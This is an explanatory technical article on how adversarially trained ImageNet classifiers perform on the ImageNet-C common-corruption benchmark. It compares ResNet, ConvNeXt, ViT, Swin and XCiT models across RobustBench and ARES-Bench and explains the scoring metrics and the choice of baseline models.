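# How adversarially trained ImageNet models perform on common image corruptions

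## What is being measured, and on which models?

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist small changes chosen by an attacker. For example, an ordinary classifier may mislabel a photograph of a dog after an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Common corruptions, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, are not chosen to fool a particular model, and a person can usually see them. Fog and blur affect a car's camera far more often than attacks do, so it matters whether adversarial training raises accuracy on such images, lowers it or has no effect.

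*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) expresses the difference between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in two formulas. In both, $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over corruptions $c$ drawn from a set $C$, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$. Adversarial robustness is the worst-case accuracy, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, where $\delta$ is a change added to the image and $b$ is a small limit on its size. The average can include corruptions of any size, while the minimum is taken over every change smaller than $b$. A model can therefore have high corruption robustness and low adversarial robustness, or the reverse.

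On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, adversarial training seems to help against both adversarial attacks and common corruptions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a standard network at 73.5% accuracy on corrupted images and two adversarially trained ones at 76.4% and 84.9% (2021 scores). Both adversarially trained networks are less accurate than the standard one on undamaged images. They are also larger, so size may explain some of the difference. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reviewed the existing literature in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* and found no agreement on whether adversarial training helps against corruptions.

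ImageNet is a harder test, with larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Its validation set holds 50,000 images. Clean accuracy is the share of these images for which the model's top guess is correct.

### The construction of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by running 15 corruption algorithms over the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. That gives 75 damaged copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The algorithms fall into four families:

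- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in poor light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper specks that bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness, the last because daylight varies.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

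Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so no two images share the same fog cloud. At the mildest severity the corruption can be hard to spot, and at the strongest it can hide the object completely. They also saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so a "Gaussian noise" image contains a little compression damage.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use the suite's 15 corruptions only for testing, not for training. They supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning models, and they allow training with different distortions, such as uniform noise. All of the corruptions are synthetic, and Croce and colleagues warn that they may differ from those that cameras produce in the real world. Later suites are meant to narrow that difference, including 3D Common Corruptions, which takes the geometry of the scene into account.

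### Corruption accuracy and mCE

Two scales are in use for ImageNet-C, and they give very different numbers for the same model. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Corruption accuracy is a plain average:

$$\text{corruption accuracy} = 1-\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}$$

RobustBench uses this scale, on a fixed sample of 5,000 validation images with all 75 kinds of damage applied to each.

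Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred to allow for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others; fog, for instance, hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. They divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and call the result the corruption error:

$$CE^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad mCE^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}CE^f_c$$

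The mean corruption error, mCE, is usually written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, turn the scale round and report 1 − mCE for the 55 ImageNet models in their benchmark, ARES-Bench, so that higher is better in every column of their tables. (They attach the name "corruption error" to the undivided error and bring AlexNet in one step later. The mCE comes out the same.)

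The scales can give conflicting results. Suppose the suite had only two corruptions, noise and brightness, and three models had the following invented errors, averaged over the five severities.

| Model | Error on noise | Error on brightness | Corruption accuracy | mCE | 1 − mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 50% | 30% | 100 | 0 |
| Model A | 72% | 30% | 49% | 70 | 30 |
| Model B | 54% | 45% | 50.5% | 75 | 25 |

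Model A has corruption errors of 72/90 = 0.80 on noise and 30/50 = 0.60 on brightness, which average to 0.70. Model B has 0.60 and 0.90, which average to 0.75. B is 1.5 points ahead on corruption accuracy but 5 points behind on 1 − mCE. The gaps differ because mCE divides each error by AlexNet's, which is 90% on noise and 50% on brightness. One percentage point of error therefore adds about 1.1 points to the noise corruption error and 2 points to the brightness one. If adversarial training raises accuracy on some corruptions and lowers it on others, the gap to a standard model can differ in size between the two scales, and in principle in sign.

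Croce and colleagues (2021) report 38.1% corruption accuracy for a standard ResNet-50. ARES-Bench (2023) gives it 23.3 on the 1 − mCE scale, which matches the mCE of 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. The two scores differ because the scales differ. Zero on the 1 − mCE scale is AlexNet's level, and Rusak and colleagues report 21.1% corruption accuracy for AlexNet. A model can also score below zero on this scale. SqueezeNet, a small network with an mCE of 104.4 in 2019, would get −4.4.

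RobustBench accuracy cannot be converted exactly to the 1 − mCE scale that ARES-Bench uses. Dividing ResNet-50's average error of 61.9% by AlexNet's 78.9% leads to an estimated 1 − mCE of about 21.6, close to the actual 23.3. The estimate is off because mCE averages the error ratios for each corruption instead of dividing the average errors, and because the RobustBench figure comes from a sample of the images. Mixing the scales can reverse the order of two models. An adversarially trained vision transformer with 36.6 in ARES-Bench looks slightly worse than a ResNet-50 with 38.1% in RobustBench, but the ResNet-50 scores only 23.3 on the ARES-Bench scale.

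Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's figure, to measure how much accuracy a model loses on corrupted images. ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, meaning it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet, even though it makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images. The distinction between total error and lost accuracy matters for adversarially trained models because most of them start with lower clean accuracy.

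### Adversarial training and the perturbation budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $L$ the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

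Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The procedure starts at the image or at a random point near it and computes how the loss would change with each pixel value. It then moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ returns any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to that limit. After a few rounds of these steps, the altered image replaces the original in an otherwise ordinary training step. The procedure then repeats for the next batch.

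Experiments support this approximation. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much worse changes. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran PGD until the loss levelled off. Doing this during ImageNet training would take too much computation, because every PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Liu and colleagues use three steps of size $2\varepsilon/3$. These add up to $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range, so the attack can reach any edge but has few steps left to refine the change it finds.

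The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 4/255 in the L∞ norm lets each value change by at most four levels, about 1.6% of the range. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, and all of them may change at once. Some models are trained under an L2 budget instead, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes. L∞ and L2 budgets are not directly comparable. A change of 4/255 in every value of that image has an L2 length of about 6.1, far outside the L2 budget of 0.5 at which Liu and colleagues also test. Snow and fog change many pixels by much more than four levels, so resistance within the L∞ budget does not guarantee resistance to them, and any benefit has to come from what the network learned during adversarial training.

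*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that changes the predicted label; and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. An image counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. This robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack could only lower it.

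The standard ResNet-50 in RobustBench (2021) has an accuracy of 76.5% on clean images and 38.1% on corrupted ones, and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a budget of 4/255. Liu and colleagues run AutoAttack on only 1,000 images to save computation, so the standard error is about 1.6 points for a score near 50%. Small differences in robust accuracy between two of their models may be due to chance.

### The architectures

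Five families of network supply nearly all the ImageNet results.

- ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the image; shortcut connections carry the input of each block past it.
- ConvNeXt (2022) is also convolutional but borrows from transformers: it cuts the image into patches at the input, uses larger filters and has fewer activation and normalisation layers.
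- ViT, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other through self-attention, a learned weighting.
- Swin is a transformer that computes attention inside local windows, shifts the windows between layers and merges patches as the network gets deeper.
- XCiT is a transformer that computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches.

The letters S, M, B and L after a model's name stand for small, medium, base and large. Liu and colleagues count 21 million parameters in ViT-S, 24 million in ResNet-50, 84 million each in ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, and 290 million in ViT-L. ConvNeXt-B therefore differs from ResNet-50 in size as well as design, with more than three times as many parameters.

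### Three standard peers

The corruption gap is a standard peer's score minus the adversarially trained model's score, on the same scale. A standard peer has the same architecture and size as the adversarially trained model but was trained without adversarial examples. Its training data and recipe (augmentation, optimiser, schedule and regularisation) can differ, so researchers can choose among three kinds of peer.

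Comparing an adversarially trained model with a standard model trained using the same recipe isolates the effect of the adversarial examples, but a recipe that suits adversarial training may suit standard training poorly. For example, Liu and colleagues set weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to zero in their adversarial training because higher values lowered robust accuracy, but zero may not be the best value for a standard model.

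Comparing an adversarially trained model with the best-performing model of the same architecture shows how far it falls short of what that architecture can achieve on the same images. Croce and colleagues (2021) list the standard ResNet-50 at 38.1% corruption accuracy and other ResNet-50s, trained without Lp-bounded adversarial training or extra data, at up to 51.6%. Using the best of these as the baseline instead of the standard model adds 13.5 points to the gap for every adversarially trained ResNet-50. Some training recipes, however, use images similar to the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues train with added noise, which resembles three of the 15 corruptions, though they report that their method also led on the non-noise corruptions.

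Comparing the robust model with a peer pre-trained on extra data shows how much corruption accuracy a user loses by choosing the robust model over the strongest alternative. The extra data is usually ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. This comparison mixes the effect of adversarial training with the effect of the extra data.

In ARES-Bench (2023), the adversarially trained ViT-B has a clean accuracy of 73.4% and scores 36.6 on 1 − mCE.

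| Standard ViT-B | Clean accuracy | 1 − mCE | Corruption gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training on ImageNet | 75.8% | 34.3 | −2.3 |
| Self-supervised training on ImageNet images (MAE), then labels | 83.6% | 49.4 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet-21K pre-training, then ImageNet | 84.6% | 57.5 | 20.9 |

Adversarial training appears to improve ViT-B's corruption robustness by 2.3 points over the normally trained model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples act as data augmentation, which ViT needs because its design builds in few assumptions about images. That may be right, but the normally trained model is a weak baseline. Its clean accuracy is 7.8 points below that of the same architecture after MAE, so the weakness comes from its training rather than its architecture. Liu and colleagues collected most of their normally trained models instead of training them, whereas their own adversarial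 recipe includes RandAugment, Mixup, random erasing, label smoothing and 300 epochs. Those ingredients could account for some or all of the improvement. Testing this would require training a ViT-B twice with the same recipe, once with adversarial examples and once without.

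## How did the public robust ResNets perform?

The earliest sign that an adversarial defence might help with ordinary image changes at this scale came in 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a public ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes. Its developers had fine-tuned it with adversarial logit pairing, which trains on adversarial examples and penalises the network when its outputs for an image and the attacked copy differ. The network changed its predictions about 40% less often under ordinary image changes, although this is a different measure from accuracy on corrupted images.

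Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how stable a network's predictions are with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly at each step, for instance by sliding, tilting or brightening. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the network's top prediction changes. If it changes at a total of $k$ steps across $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is $k/(m(n-1))$. Noise frames do not build on each other, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead. An ordinary ResNet-18 changes its top prediction at 15.6% of steps when an image gradually changes scale. On Tiny ImageNet-P, adversarial logit pairing cut the flip probability, averaged over the types of change, by 41%. A second measure, which tracks how far the top five predictions change places, fell by 40%.

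This score does not depend on the correct label. A network that labels a dog as a cat in every frame has a flip probability of zero, so a network can become more stable without becoming more accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that VGG networks, an older convolutional design, do worse than ResNets on corrupted images but can be just as stable or more so. Adversarial logit pairing is also a doubtful example of a robust model, because Engstrom and colleagues had bypassed the defence in 2018. The result was a reason to test adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C, but it was not enough to predict how they would perform.

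### Two ResNets about ten points behind

Rusak and colleagues ran that test in 2020. They took three networks that other groups had trained adversarially on ImageNet and compared each with a standard network.

- The ResNet-50 came from Shafahi and colleagues (2019), who made adversarial training cheaper by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack.
- The ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, came from Xie and colleagues (2019), who had added a layer that removes noise from the network's internal features.
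- The AlexNet came from Shafahi and colleagues (2018), who had trained it against universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that fools the network on most images.

Rusak and colleagues report corruption accuracy for all 15 corruptions and for the 12 that are not noise. The 1 − mCE column below is calculated from the accuracies on each corruption in their appendix. The same calculation reproduces the published 23.3 for the standard ResNet-50.

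| Network | Training | Corruption accuracy | Without noise | 1 − mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 39.2% | 42.3% | 23.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% | 10.8 |
| ResNet-152 | Standard | 45.0% | 47.9% | 30.7 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | Adversarial | 35.0% | 35.9% | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | Standard | 21.1% | 23.9% | 0 |
| AlexNet | Universal adversarial | 22.2% | 23.1% | 1.3 |

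The corruption gap is 10.1 points for ResNet-50 and 10.0 for ResNet-152, and about half of each comes from fog and contrast. On the 1 − mCE scale, the gaps grow to roughly 12.5 points, mostly because mCE divides by AlexNet's errors.

The adversarially trained ResNet-152 trails the standard one by 10.0 points across all corruptions. It nearly matches the standard network on noise, averaging 31.5% against 33.2%, but trails by 12.0 points on the other corruptions. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 trails its standard counterpart by almost as much on noise (9.4 points) as on the other corruptions (10.3 points).

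Using a larger network barely changed the gap in corruption accuracy between standard and adversarial training. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 adds 5.8 points under standard training and 5.9 under adversarial training, and the adversarially trained ResNet-152 still does worse than a standard ResNet-50. Two pairs are thin evidence for a trend, though, and these differ in more than size. The two groups used different training methods, and only one added a denoising layer, so a less favourable method could be masking a benefit of size.

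Universal adversarial training raised AlexNet's score by 1.1 points to 22.2%, which Rusak and colleagues point out is still very low. All of the gain came from the three noise corruptions, where average accuracy rose from 9.9% to 18.5%. Average accuracy on the other twelve fell from 23.9% to 23.1%.

They also checked whether their adversarially trained ResNet-50 was robust to attack, and whether robustness to corruptions carries over to attacks. They used a very small L∞ budget of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixteenth of 4/255. Under attack, the standard ResNet-50 fell from 75.2% to 18.1%, while the adversarially trained one fell only from 60.5% to 58.5%. A third ResNet-50, which Rusak and colleagues had fine-tuned on images with added Gaussian noise, kept its clean accuracy (75.3%) and reached 28.1% under attack. Even with the noise corruptions excluded, its corruption accuracy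 was 47.1%, 4.8 points above the standard network's. Training for corruptions therefore improved adversarial robustness a little, whereas adversarial training lowered corruption accuracy. These results are weak evidence about larger attacks, since a model may gain at 0.001 and still fail completely at 4/255.

### Why the early results disagreed

Rusak and colleagues name two earlier findings that their result contradicts. One is the adversarial logit pairing result, which they describe as a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures are for Tiny ImageNet-P, which measures stability rather than accuracy, so the two papers do not really conflict. Rusak and colleagues add that the defence was later found to be inadequate against attacks, which further weakens it as evidence about adversarially robust networks.

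The other is a real disagreement about accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019) argued that adversarial and corruption robustness are linked and that raising one should raise the other. It reported that adversarial training can help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Rusak and colleagues, however, summarise its results as mixed: adversarially trained networks lost a lot of accuracy on certain corruptions, and the one tested on corrupted MNIST digits did worse than a standard network. The paper did not test adversarially trained classifiers on ImageNet.

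Rusak and colleagues found, as Ford and colleagues had, that adversarial training lowers accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits. MNIST images are even smaller than CIFAR-10's, so this is evidence against the idea that adversarial training helps on small images and hurts on large ones.

A demonstration by Croce and colleagues fits better with a second explanation, that the losses on particular corruptions are much the same on the two datasets and only the average differs. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, their standard network is 74.4% accurate, while three networks trained against L∞ attacks score between 22.0% and 38.8%. Yet they note that adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when they average over all corruptions. Adversarially trained networks thus do badly in fog on both datasets, but gains on other corruptions outweigh this loss only on CIFAR-10. Rusak and colleagues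 ran no experiment to isolate the cause of this difference.

Their third disagreement is with Kang and colleagues (2019), who found on a 100-class subset of ImageNet that adversarial training improves robustness to elastic distortion and JPEG artefacts. Rusak and colleagues object that the adversarially trained ResNet-152 does slightly worse than the standard one on both. But their own ResNet-50 results are closer to Kang's. Adversarial training took that network from 45.2% to 45.4% on elastic distortion and from 53.4% to 56.3% on JPEG compression. Only the ResNet-152 results contradict Kang's, and the effect is not large for either network.

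### The released models

Two releases made robust ImageNet networks easy to obtain. Engstrom and colleagues published a ResNet-50 with their *Robustness* software library in October 2019. Salman and colleagues (2020) released ResNets of several sizes with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, a study of how well such networks adapt to new tasks. Croce and colleagues included networks from both groups in RobustBench, in the category for L∞ attacks of up to 4/255. All of these networks were trained only on ImageNet.

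Only one of these networks, the Wide-ResNet-50-2 from Salman and colleagues, has a score in RobustBench's ImageNet-C table. It is as deep as a ResNet-50 but has wider layers and more than twice as many parameters. In the 2021 paper, its clean accuracy is 68.46%, compared with 76.52% for a standard ResNet-50. Its corruption accuracy is 34.60%, which is 3.5 points lower than the standard ResNet-50's 38.12%.

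An error in the evaluation code affected these scores. The ImageNet-C images were already 224 by 224 pixels, but the code enlarged them to 256 by 256 and then cropped them to the central 224 by 224, which removed about 23% of each picture. Croce and colleagues corrected this in May 2022, and most scores rose by one to two points.

| Network | Training | Corruption accuracy, 2021 | Corruption accuracy, corrected | Clean accuracy, corrected table |
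|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Several augmentations combined | 51.61% | 52.90% | 76.86% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised images only | 37.95% | 39.92% | 60.08% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 38.12% | 39.48% | 76.72% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Adversarial, L∞ | 34.60% | 36.09% | 68.64% |

The correction hardly changes the difference between the robust and standard networks, which is now 3.4 points. Chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain this difference. With 5,000 images, the standard error of each score is at most 0.7 points, and both networks were tested on the same images.

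The standard ResNet-50 is a plain baseline, trained with a simple recipe and no heavy augmentation. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists its weights as the first ImageNet set in the vision library torchvision. Rusak and colleagues also took their standard ResNet-50 from torchvision, and their 39.2% on the full test set is close to the corrected 39.48%.

The 3.4-point difference is between a large robust network and a smaller standard one, so it does not show that newer robust networks had closed most of the ten-point gap. A fairer comparison would use a Wide-ResNet-50-2 trained without adversarial examples, but RobustBench has no ImageNet-C score for one.

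A standard Wide-ResNet-50-2 would probably beat the standard ResNet-50, because larger versions of a design tend to do better on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE falls from 73.4 for DenseNet-121 to 66.4 for the larger DenseNet-161, and from 68.2 for ResNeXt-50 to 62.2 for ResNeXt-101. If widening a ResNet-50 helped as much as deepening it to a ResNet-152 did in Rusak and colleagues' test, the standard Wide-ResNet-50-2 would score about 45% and the corruption gap would be about nine points. This is a rough guess, since extra width and depth may not help equally, but a gap of 3.4 points is more likely to be too small than too large.

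The mismatch in size also sharpens the contrast with CIFAR-10, where the robust networks had the same kind of advantage and came out ahead.

Geirhos and colleagues (2019) trained the stylised-image network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of other pictures, so that texture became a poor guide to the label. It is 8.6 points less accurate than the robust Wide-ResNet-50-2 on clean images but 3.8 points more accurate on corrupted ones. The robust network's low clean accuracy may therefore not fully explain its low corruption accuracy.

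### Later robust ResNets

By May 2026, RobustBench's ImageNet table for L∞ attacks had grown to 29 robust models, many of them transformers and ConvNeXts. The seven ResNets and close relatives are listed below, with scores from Croce and colleagues. They include the two releases above and networks from Wong and colleagues (2020), who studied fast adversarial training; Peng and colleagues (2023), who redesigned the Wide-ResNet for robustness; and Chen and colleagues (2024), who filtered the training data to save computation.

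| Network | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Engstrom, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% | No score |
| ResNet-50 | Wong, 2020 | 55.62% | 26.24% | No score |
| ResNet-18 | Salman, 2020 | 52.92% | 25.32% | No score |
| ResNet-50 | Salman, 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% | No score |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Salman, 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 36.09% |
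| RaWideResNet-101-2 | Peng, 2023 | 73.44% | 48.94% | No score |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Chen, 2024 | 68.76% | 40.60% | No score |

(The 2021 paper lists the Wong network as a ResNet-18 and the smallest Salman network as a ResNet-50; the later table swaps them back.)

Between 2019 and 2023, the best robust accuracy in this group rose by almost 20 points and the best clean accuracy by almost 11. But the ImageNet-C table has had no new entries since April 2022, and its only model trained against Lp-bounded attacks is still the Wide-ResNet-50-2 from 2020, which ranks eleventh of twelve, ahead of AlexNet. A score for the Peng network would be the most informative addition, because its clean accuracy is within about three points of the standard ResNet-50's. ARES-Bench (2023) is the larger source of scores for robust and standard ResNets on a common scale, and it also covers the newer architectures.

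## Do adversarially trained ConvNeXts and transformers close the gap?

Adversarially trained ConvNeXts and transformers do much better on corrupted images than the robust ResNets did, but standard models have improved too, and most of the gap remains. ARES-Bench (Liu et al., 2023) compares standard and adversarially trained versions of 14 architectures. The standard version scores higher on ImageNet-C for 13 of them. The exception is ViT-B, whose standard version is unusually weak.

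### How ARES-Bench works

The benchmark has 55 models. Twenty-four had ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, nine had ImageNet-21K pre-training, three had self-supervised pre-training, and 19 had adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained 12 of these 19 themselves: ResNets, a Wide-ResNet-50, ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins. They trained all 12 against L∞ attacks of up to 4/255, generated with three-step PGD. The other seven came from earlier releases and include all three robust XCiTs, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2022.

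Liu and colleagues test each model on ten sets of images without adversarial attacks and average the results into a score for "natural robustness". Three sets closely resemble the training data: the ImageNet validation set, the same set with revised labels, and a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. Four contain pictures that differ from the training data in background, viewpoint or style, or that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. The last three are ImageNet-C, a set of images repainted to remove their texture, and a set of black-and-white sketches. Only ImageNet-C measures common corruptions, so a model can have a higher average but do worse on ImageNet-C.

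The table gives their 2023 scores. The last column is arithmetic: the standard model's 1 − mCE minus the robust model's.

| Architecture | Parameters | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | 1 − mCE, standard | 1 − mCE, robust | Corruption gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24M | 75.9% | 66.1% | 23.3 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 42M | 77.3% | 70.4% | 29.6 | 20.6 | 9.0 |
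| ResNet-152 | 57M | 78.2% | 72.4% | 30.7 | 24.4 | 6.3 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 66M | 81.5% | 70.1% | 40.4 | 18.5 | 21.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48M | 83.2% | 76.1% | 50.5 | 36.5 | 14.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84M | 83.8% | 77.1% | 53.2 | 38.8 | 14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189M | 84.3% | 78.1% | 55.4 | 40.7 | 14.7 |
| ViT-S | 21M | 74.4% | 70.2% | 32.0 | 27.8 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B | 83M | 75.8% | 73.4% | 34.3 | 36.6 | −2.3 |
| XCiT-S | 45M | 82.4% | 73.3% | 50.1 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
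| XCiT-M | 80M | 82.6% | 74.1% | 50.5 | 30.2 | 20.3 |
| XCiT-L | 180M | 83.0% | 75.1% | 50.2 | 32.0 | 18.2 |
| Swin-S | 47M | 83.2% | 75.8% | 45.1 | 37.1 | 8.0 |
| Swin-B | 84M | 83.4% | 76.8% | 45.6 | 39.3 | 6.3 |

Each score comes from a single training run, and results vary slightly between runs, so a difference of a point or less between two gaps means little.

### Robust models improve with size and newer designs

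Larger robust models score higher on ImageNet-C than smaller ones of the same family, except for the Wide-ResNet-50. Scores in the table range from 15.3 for ResNet-50 to 40.7 for ConvNeXt-L. Swin-L has the highest score of any robust model in the benchmark, 43.4, but is not in the table because its only standard counterpart was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

The newer designs seem to matter more than size. ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S have fewer parameters than ResNet-152 but score about 12 points higher after adversarial training. Going from ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-L, which has four times the parameters, adds only 4.2 points. Architecture doesn't account for all 12 points, though, because the training also differed. Liu and colleagues trained their ConvNeXts and transformers for 300 epochs with the AdamW optimiser, and the ResNets for 95 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent, because some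 of the newer training methods did not suit the ResNets.

Among adversarially trained models, those with higher corruption scores also resist attacks better. Robust accuracy at 4/255 is 34.1% for ResNet-50, 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 62.3% for Swin-L. The loss in corruption score from adversarial training appears only when each model is compared with a standard model of the same architecture.

Whether a robust model performs better on corrupted images therefore depends on which standard model it replaces. The smallest robust ConvNeXt (36.5) beats a standard ResNet-152 (30.7). The robust Swin-L beats every standard ResNet in the table, including the Wide-ResNet-50, but scores below all the standard Swins, ConvNeXts and XCiTs. The lowest-scoring of those is Swin-S (45.1), which has a quarter of Swin-L's parameters.

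### The gap depends heavily on the standard peer

The robust ConvNeXt stays between 14 and 15 points behind the standard one at all three sizes. From S to L, the standard model gains 4.9 points and the robust one gains 4.2. The relative gap in errors also grows, with the robust model's mCE 28% higher than the standard model's at size S and 33% higher at size L.

The gap narrows with size for XCiT, from 21.6 to 18.2 points, and for Swin, from 8.0 to 6.3. In both families the robust models improve while the standard ones barely do. The standard XCiT gains 0.1 points between S and L, even though its parameters quadruple, and the standard Swin gains 0.5 between S and B. The Swin design can score higher, since ImageNet-21K pre-training takes the standard Swin-B from 45.6 to 56.4. Larger robust models therefore close part of the gap when their standard counterparts have stopped gaining much from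 ordinary ImageNet training, which is a weaker result than robust models catching up.

Swin has a smaller gap than ConvNeXt almost entirely because its standard version handles corruptions worse. At sizes S and B, the robust Swins and ConvNeXts are within 0.6 points of each other. The standard versions have nearly the same clean accuracy, but the standard ConvNeXts lead by 5.4 and 7.6 points on ImageNet-C. Swin's small gap therefore doesn't show that transformers lose less to adversarial training than convolutional networks.

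XCiT has some of the largest gaps, and its standard and robust models are also among the least well matched pairs. The robust versions come from a different group, which used its own training recipe, and they are also weaker against attacks. XCiT-L has a robust accuracy of 49.6%, about ten points below ConvNeXt-L. The sizes may differ too. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for training and testing robust models, lists the published robust models as XCiT-S12 and XCiT-M12, and describes the M12 as similar in scale to Swin-S. Liu and colleagues give Swin-S 47 million parameters and XCiT-M 80 million, which suggests the standard XCiT-M is a deeper network than the robust one. A size difference would explain little of the gap, because standard XCiTs score about the same at every size. Comparing the robust XCiT-M with the standard XCiT-S, which has 45 million parameters,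 gives a gap of 19.9 points instead of 20.3.

Across the whole table, the gap is smaller when the standard model has lower clean accuracy. It averages 5.0 points for the five standard models below 79% (the three ordinary ResNets and the two ViTs) and 15.5 points for the nine above 81%.

The ResNet gaps are probably too small, because the standard ResNet-50 matches the plain 2019 baseline, whereas Liu and colleagues trained their robust ResNets with RandAugment, Mixup and random erasing, which can help on corrupted images with or without adversarial examples. An older robust ResNet-152 with denoising layers, tested by Rusak and colleagues, scores 17.5 in the same benchmark. Its gap is 13.2 points, twice that of the newer robust ResNet-152. The older network's larger perturbation budget may explain part of this difference, and the newer one's augmentation may explain another part.

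The ConvNeXt and Swin pairs are better matched. Liu and colleagues adapted Swin's standard training recipe for adversarial training and used it for both families. They note that recent standard models of both families already use most of the same training methods. Some settings still differ, such as weight decay, but heavy augmentation of only one model in each pair is unlikely to be the main reason for these gaps.

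### Why Wide-ResNet-50 has the largest gap

Wide-ResNet-50's gap of 21.9 points is probably so large because its standard version was trained with a stronger recipe than the other standard ResNets, not because adversarial training does far more damage to wide ResNets than to deep ones. The standard Wide-ResNet-50 is 3.3 points more accurate than the standard ResNet-152 on clean images and 9.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-C, with only slightly more parameters. But among the robust versions, which Liu and colleagues trained themselves, Wide-ResNet-50 is less accurate than both ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 on clean and corrupted images.

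A benchmark with matched training recipes supports this reading. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures for up to 100 epochs each, with the same simple augmentation. ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 came third and fourth on ImageNet-C. Wide-ResNet-50, also among the 49, finished outside the top five, so it did worse on corruptions than ResNet-101 under the same recipe.

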